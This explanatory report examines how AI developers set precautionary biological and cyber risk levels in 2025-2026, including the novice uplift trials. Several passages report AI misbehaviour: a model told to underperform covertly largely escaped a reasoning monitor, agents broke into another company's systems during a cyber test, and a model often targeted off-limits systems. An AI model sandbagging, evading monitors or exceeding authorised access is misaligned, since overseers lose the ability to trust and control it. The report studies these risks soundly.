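Later summaries left out some of this detail. The update's press release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, said several developers could not rule out that their models might help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, although OpenAI's stated uncertainty had been about biology. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) grouped Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers whose tests "could not rule out" misuse, which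 matches the wording in Google's model card. But it also listed "enhanced security measures" among the protections the three had adopted, whereas Google had said its existing security already met the standard for Deep Think.

By February 2026 the decisions had become one of the main developments of the previous year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped write, mentions them in its conclusion alongside gold-medal results in mathematics and more frequent reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It says "several developers" added safeguards after they could not rule out that their models would help novices, and that policymakers face a "markedly different" landscape.

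These accounts publicized the decisions more than they independently confirmed them. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every source that an AI company published or that company employees mostly wrote. In the October update, every source for the three companies' decisions has an asterisk, as do all five sources cited on how AI might help someone build a biological weapon.

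## Human trials that tested the 2025 judgments

In 2024 OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students written tasks about creating a biological threat, and found that access to GPT-4 improved their answers slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The models of 2025 did much better on biology tests, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, as a co-author of a later laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026). Three teams published trials with novices between December 2025 and February 2026, two in laboratories and one at computers. None of the trials established whether the models had the capability that developers had been unable to rule out.

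### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 76 participants were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

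Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no protocol, and they trained participants only in safety and the general use of language models. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

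The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and cannot replicate by itself. Active Site noted that it is generally considered simpler to make than influenza.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
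| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted everyone who had enrolled. Cell culture came closest (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5 percent of those without, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). However, the team did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than its *p*-value suggests.

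The models also seem to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because a participant who starts a task early in the trial is also more likely to reach its later steps.

Safeguards probably do not explain the weak result. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the system Anthropic had added to Claude Opus 4 was not blocking answers. Hong and colleagues do not report removing the models' trained refusals, but the tasks used harmless materials and were unlikely to trigger them. By contrast, safeguards were apparently on in OpenAI's novice quizzes.

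The trial tested access to a group of models that participants could choose among freely. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start, and Claude models accounted for about a quarter of the text that participants generated. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues do not name ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think among the models offered, so the trial provides evidence about OpenAI's and Google's decisions mainly through similar models.

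### What four successes against five can show

So few people completed the core tasks that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead of the control group. The control group had five successes, so the group with models would have needed 13 in total for a statistically significant lead under the trial's own test.

Hong and colleagues had expected higher completion rates and chose the trial's size assuming that 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the group with models would finish. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 12 and 27 percent. The team calculated that, with the actual control rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise to about 12 percent. By a standard formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting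 that effect would take over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

The team combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It treats the tasks as related, so results from tasks with many successes, such as cell culture, also inform the estimates for tasks with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill. The analysis produced two estimates of how many times more likely a person is to succeed with the AI models than without them.

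| Outcome | Estimated uplift | 95% credible interval | Chance that the models help at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, so most of the evidence for a positive effect comes from the other results included in the model. Relying on those results is reasonable if help with growing cells predicts help with producing a virus, but the trial cannot confirm that it does. The analysis also deserves less weight than the main measure because the team devised it after seeing how few people had finished.

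Both intervals end below an uplift factor of 2.8, Anthropic's limit of acceptable risk, which Claude Opus 4 had approached in the written planning trial. A laboratory trial is closer than a written one to what that limit was meant to apply to, so these results are more reassuring than the evidence Anthropic had when it released the model.

The trial still does not rule the capability out. Anthropic's limit concerned the whole process of making a weapon, while the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. Small gains could also multiply over a long project. An uplift of 1.42 at each of three independent steps would make success 2.9 times as likely, although the model's direct estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. Participants had 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, whereas the attacker described in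 Anthropic's policy has up to a year. The trial also measured average performance, while OpenAI's experts had worried about unusually resourceful novices.

OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help is even harder to apply. If a 40 percent better chance at each task counts as meaningful, the best estimate meets the threshold, but the interval also includes no help at all. The trial makes a very large hands-on uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate uplift, which the thresholds might also cover.

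### Hard questions at a computer

Eight days after the laboratory results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. The study compared novices with and without access to models on eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Most of the team worked at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without models.

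Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in the two groups. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly 3.5 times, so quoting 4.16 as a ratio of accuracy slightly overstates the result. The two measures are close when success is rare, and the difference grows as success becomes more common.

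The effect varied greatly between tasks.

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments with code | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which novices scored 25.3 percent and experts 32.5 percent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model or ask a colleague, so their scores do not measure the best a specialist could do.

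The novices' scores on the written tests came from only ten people. Each answered many questions in both conditions, which reduces the effect of individual ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Some participants also had experience in testing language models, which most attackers would lack. Others found a few of the public questions online, so the team stopped collecting data on one test early.

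The models in this study kept their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6 percent of the participants who used the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use in biology. That conclusion is too broad to cover the protections described earlier, because most participants used models that the developers had released without a precautionary designation, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, and only 11 percent of participants used it.

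For the same reason, the study is as relevant to the models that developers cleared in early 2025 as to the ones they restricted. The tests measure advice and design work, while every threshold concerns creating a weapon or causing mass casualties. If a large gain on these tests amounted to meaningful help in making a weapon, OpenAI was wrong to place o3 below High in April. Zhang and colleagues described whether their results carry over to a physical laboratory as an urgent, open question. Their study shows a large uplift in knowledge, which earlier tests of models alone could only suggest, but it doesn't settle whether the models have the capability defined in the frameworks.

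Even so, they argued that governments and developers must either show that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger protections. This is close to the default in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

### The pilot with o1

The earliest of the three trials used an older model, OpenAI's o1. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, the participants tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use o1. Anyone who failed could try once more.

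| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis then found proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 was ahead in every row, but by only one person in the last two. If o1 had no effect, that group would lead by at least one person about half the time, given seven finishers among ten people. Even if all five people with o1 had finished, a result of five finishers against three would not have been statistically significant.

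The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so that everyone could try as much of the procedure as possible. This helped identify where people had trouble, but it probably raised the success rate in both groups and made it harder to see what o1 contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues described the study as a pilot without enough statistical power, and said only that its results were consistent with uplift. The study provides almost no evidence about whether o1 would have met a 2025 threshold, and even less about the stronger models that followed.

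Their advice on designing such trials is more useful than the success rates. They recommended a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, because a trial cannot show that a model helps with something people can do without it. The core sequence in Hong and colleagues' trial was that hard, but nearly everyone with a model failed it too, which left almost nothing to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested dividing the work into separate parts that each participant can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would reduce this problem. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus.

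### Why written and laboratory uplift differ

The same generation of models roughly tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but made little clear difference in the laboratory. These results are compatible because the trials measured different things and their control groups had very different chances of success.

The Virology Capabilities Test avoids questions whose answers are easy to look up, so a novice with only a search engine was bound to do badly on it. Common laboratory procedures are much better documented, so a model has less to add to what people can find online. In Hong and colleagues' trial, over half of the control group learned to keep human cells alive without a model, far more than the team had expected, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

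Zhang and colleagues' long-form virology task may be another example. The organisers gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. They thought the paper was the likely reason. The result is uncertain, though, because they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and the models sometimes refused to help. If the organisers were right, the size of the uplift depends heavily on whether the control group can find the key source, and a real attacker's situation could resemble either trial.

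Wrong answers also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test, where each affects only one question. Following bad advice at the bench can waste a week, and a novice may not be able to tell whether the advice or their own technique was at fault. A score of 28 percent on the virology test beats the average expert, but nearly three in four answers were still wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of Hong and colleagues' study, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

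Getting good advice from a model also takes skill, because a novice at the bench has to notice what matters and describe it, whereas test questions are already written in expert terms. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Yet those who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so encouraging people to use a model may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent and the assisted novices 25.3 percent. A developer that tests only the model will therefore overestimate how much it helps today's novices, though novices may improve with practice.

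Some knowledge is also hard to convey in text. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This supports the sceptics' objection that written tests miss hands-on obstacles, although the problem here was the model's incorrect information, not the volunteers' manual skill.

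### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The distinction matters for later models because better advice would remove only one of the two obstacles. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, tried to separate the two by re-examining the notebooks and conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the one task on which the group with models did worse.

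Before starting that task at the bench, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a set of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. A capable model could determine both from the sequences alone. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people in the group with models requested the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made poor bench skills look like the main obstacle.

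Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. They recounted by looking at what each person actually used in their final attempt:

- 60 people requested materials;
- 33 of them used the right pieces of DNA;
- 29 of those also used a method that could work;
- 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 of 29 (41 percent), not 12 of 56 (21 percent). About half of the people who requested materials could not have succeeded, however skilled they were, because they had already made a mistake that a better model could have prevented.

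As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started with the right pieces and method, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have completed the task. That is 32 percent, or about 1.8 times the control group's 18 percent, whereas the group actually did slightly worse than the control group. The estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one task, and over half would still have failed even if everyone had chosen correctly.

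*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio staff, makes the broader case against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The control group's success at cell culture supports this claim to some extent, because experts had expected that task to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. The results for DNA assembly and virus production support it less well. For each task, over 80 percent of participants did not succeed within eight weeks, even with expert-level models and a fully stocked laboratory.

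### Models released since the trials

By autumn 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The published trials are therefore better evidence about the models behind the 2025 decisions than about the ones people were using when the results appeared. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test in May 2026, compared with 43.8 percent for o3 a year earlier.

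Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in the DNA task, and handled badly written questions much better. They expected that a new trial could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, since vague questions and undetected errors were two of the main problems for novices, but the experts and forecasters who predicted the first trial's results had expected far more uplift than it found.

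Forecasters expected the danger to grow by less than the uplift. Anthropic had placed significant additional risk at a fivefold uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with that result, if a repeat of the trial found it.

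## Cyber and biological designations from late 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI never confirmed the precautionary biological designations they made in 2025. In autumn 2026 both companies were still putting stronger biological safeguards on new models without having shown that the models needed them. OpenAI resolved a similar doubt about cyber capabilities much faster. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had.

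### The Claude models that followed Opus 4

Anthropic released four more Claude models in 2025 and kept ASL-3 for three of them.

| Model | Released | Standard | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 | "a precautionary measure" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 risks not clearly ruled out |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | Need for ASL-3 ruled out |
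| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | "the model's demonstrated capabilities" |

Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 largely inherited their ASL-3 status from Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required a new full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 defines this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale, or six months of accumulated improvements. Neither model met this threshold, so Anthropic could extend Opus 4's designation to them without resolving the doubt behind it. In its Transparency Hub, an online summary of its models, Anthropic (2026) described ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.5 as "a precautionary, provisional action", the same words it had used for Opus 4.

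Anthropic was still able to rule out a high-risk designation for Haiku 4.5, a small model. Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4 in most test categories and slightly above it in one. This comparison is only as reliable as the decision to rule out the designation for Sonnet 4, which rested on disputed evidence.

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that it had applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", and it did not repeat the word "precautionary". The phrase probably means only that Anthropic had looked at the test results, not that they proved the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic used almost the same phrase in the Transparency Hub for Haiku 4.5, which it had cleared, and for Sonnet 4.5, whose status it had left open. In July 2026 it also wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes our threshold", which would be odd if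 it had established eight months earlier that Opus 4.5 did.

Anthropic appears never to have published a final finding on Opus 4 either. In the October 2026 edition of the hub, it lists the model as retired and still gives the original explanation, that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It had reserved the right to lift the protections if further study showed that the model did not need them. Once each new flagship model needed the same protections, Anthropic had little to gain from determining whether Opus 4 had needed them.

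By then Anthropic was finding it harder to judge whether its models had reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which it described as the ability to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. It concluded that Opus 4.5 was below this level, but that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked. In a trial, experts using the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, though their protocols still would not have worked. Anthropic also admitted that it had a limited understanding of state programmes, partly because the relevant information is restricted, and better tests of the model would not fix that.

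### What Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 changed

Anthropic had already begun to avoid some of these yes-or-no decisions. Its policy required a report on whether a model might sabotage its developers' work if the model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning it could do a junior researcher's work. In November 2025 Anthropic decided to write such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". In February 2026 it met the threshold's requirements for Claude Opus 4.6, though it said it believed the model was below the threshold.

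Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, also from February 2026, put more emphasis on the overall level of risk. Anthropic now regularly publishes Risk Reports, which assess what its models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the analysis in the last report. The capability thresholds remain. Under the 2025 policy, whether a model crossed a threshold determined which standard applied, but it is now considered as part of a larger argument about risk.

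This approach can record changes that a threshold would miss. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological misuse of Claude Opus 4.7 to be "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. It described the risk as "low but not negligible" for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. All three models had the same threshold status. In its summaries, Anthropic did not explain the change or define the terms numerically, so outsiders can see that its estimate rose but not by how much.

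A judgement of "low" is also harder to dispute than a test score. Critics of the 2025 decisions could point out that Opus 4 had passed a mark Anthropic set in advance, or that a mark was impossible to reach. They have fewer specifics to challenge when one word sums up capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. However, the old thresholds depended on words like "significantly", and Anthropic had been unable for a year to establish whether its models met them.

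### CB-1, CB-2 and Claude Opus 5.5

Under the new policy Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons against two threat models:

- **CB-1:** the model can give people with only basic technical training significant help in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can give the same degree of help to a moderately resourced team with expert support, and the weapon could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

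CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold without the radiological and nuclear parts. CB-2 concerns expert-backed teams, whereas CBRN-4 concerned state programmes. Anthropic uses "known weapons" as shorthand for CB-1 and "novel weapons" for CB-2, presumably because it expects damage on the CB-2 scale to require a new agent.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, using different kinds of reasoning for the two decisions.

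The CB-1 decision is still a precaution. Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people with basic training produce known weapons. The logic is sound, since a company that cannot clear one model cannot clear an equally capable one. But the argument adds no evidence about whether any of the models gives that help. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, though it had cleared the previous Haiku model a year earlier. It used only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 because the model was not at the frontier.

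Anthropic's wording has been inconsistent. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had capabilities in areas like biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves", and that it thought Sonnet 5 could significantly help with known weapons. Both statements read like findings. The more doubtful wording from July is probably the better guide to the company's position, because it addresses the question directly and Anthropic used it again for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

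Anthropic claimed to have ruled out the CB-2 capability in Opus 5.5. The model performed similarly to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also placed below the threshold, and expert red-teamers found the same weaknesses in both. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human experts.

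The last weakness is less reassuring for CB-2 than it would be for CB-1, because an expert-backed team can catch mistakes more easily than a novice can. The weakness matters most if the team needs the model to replace a missing specialist. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 also has the "frog-boiling" risk that Anthropic warned of in 2025, since Mythos 5.1 had itself shown modest gains over its predecessors on automated tests. The red-teaming is therefore the more important part of the case.

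Although Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, Anthropic gave it broader safeguards that restrict some dual-use biology research. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same formal status, CB-1 but not CB-2, and did not get these restrictions. Anthropic judged both to be well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities relevant to novel weapons. The threshold therefore no longer determines the safeguards by itself. A model closer to the next level gets more safeguards, much as Google DeepMind added safeguards to Deep Think after an alert.

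### OpenAI's biological designation a year later

OpenAI kept treating its main new models as High in biology. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) for GPT-5.2 repeated that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that its models could help a novice cause severe harm, but that they "remain on the cusp" of being able to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra's High designation in biology and chemistry both as a finding and as a precaution. In the assessment summary, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level. In the detailed section, it wrote that models like this should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. The detailed section explains the reasoning and is more reliable, but someone who reads only the summary would take the designation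 for a finding.

OpenAI now based the High designation on test scores, whereas in August 2025 it had treated GPT-5 as High mainly to be ready for later models.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols with an error to fix | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
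| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on what the model could do. On that basis, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. It passed the test of unwritten know-how only because of this adjustment. The two scores imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or held back on 16. It would have needed to get 11 of those 16 right to exceed the threshold. That is plausible, because it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the questions it refused may have been harder.

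These scores still don't establish that Astra helps novices in a laboratory. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests Astra passed were saturated or nearly saturated, and was considering retiring them. Astra scored slightly below the 43 percent on the protocol test that OpenAI first reported for o3 in April 2025. SecureBio found a clearer improvement on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Astra correctly answered 57.8 percent of the questions it didn't refuse, the highest score SecureBio had seen. But Astra was about level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on SecureBio's human pathogen test, and did worse than that model on World-Class Biology.

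The new reasoning has one advantage over the readiness argument, which is that OpenAI cited laboratory studies as evidence that could change its conclusion and end the designation.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, which covers models that could help experts develop dangerous new threats or complete the engineering work without people. It used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. Astra came closest when predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI called its thresholds preliminary.

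Low scores rule out a capability only if the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and conceal that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when instructed to, but does not show that it did so in the biology tests.

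### Cyber: from precaution to finding

OpenAI's first cyber designation followed the same path as its biological one. In late 2025, OpenAI placed its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cyber but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It judged that GPT-5.2 had no "plausible chance" of reaching High, and the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* placed the coding version of that model below High too.

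On 5 February 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.2, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence but "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model met the High threshold. The designation brought monitoring and a trusted access programme for advanced cyber work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, less carefully called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), which implied that OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

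Six months later, OpenAI reported the same uncertainty one level higher. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said that after several days of tests and expert assessments it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It compared this to June 2025, when it had announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology.

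A model reaches the Critical level in cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes what changed the company's mind. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. This was weak evidence, because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one.

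To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer outside the browser once the browser opened a web file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

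OpenAI could observe much of the cyber capability it was worried about, because a company can safely test whether an exploit works on its own machines. For the biological designations, it had to infer the capability from written answers and harmless laboratory tasks.

The designation still required some judgement. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also explained the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a little weaker than the formal wording, "without human intervention". The working exploits are strong evidence that Astra can do this kind of work, but concluding that it can do so across many systems goes somewhat beyond the published examples.

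OpenAI acted on its August doubt before the September finding. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. Its framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model because the model itself might cause harm. Such harm had already occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test. In simulations based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that such results do not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

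OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers on its own after an initial prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive work, though it stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.
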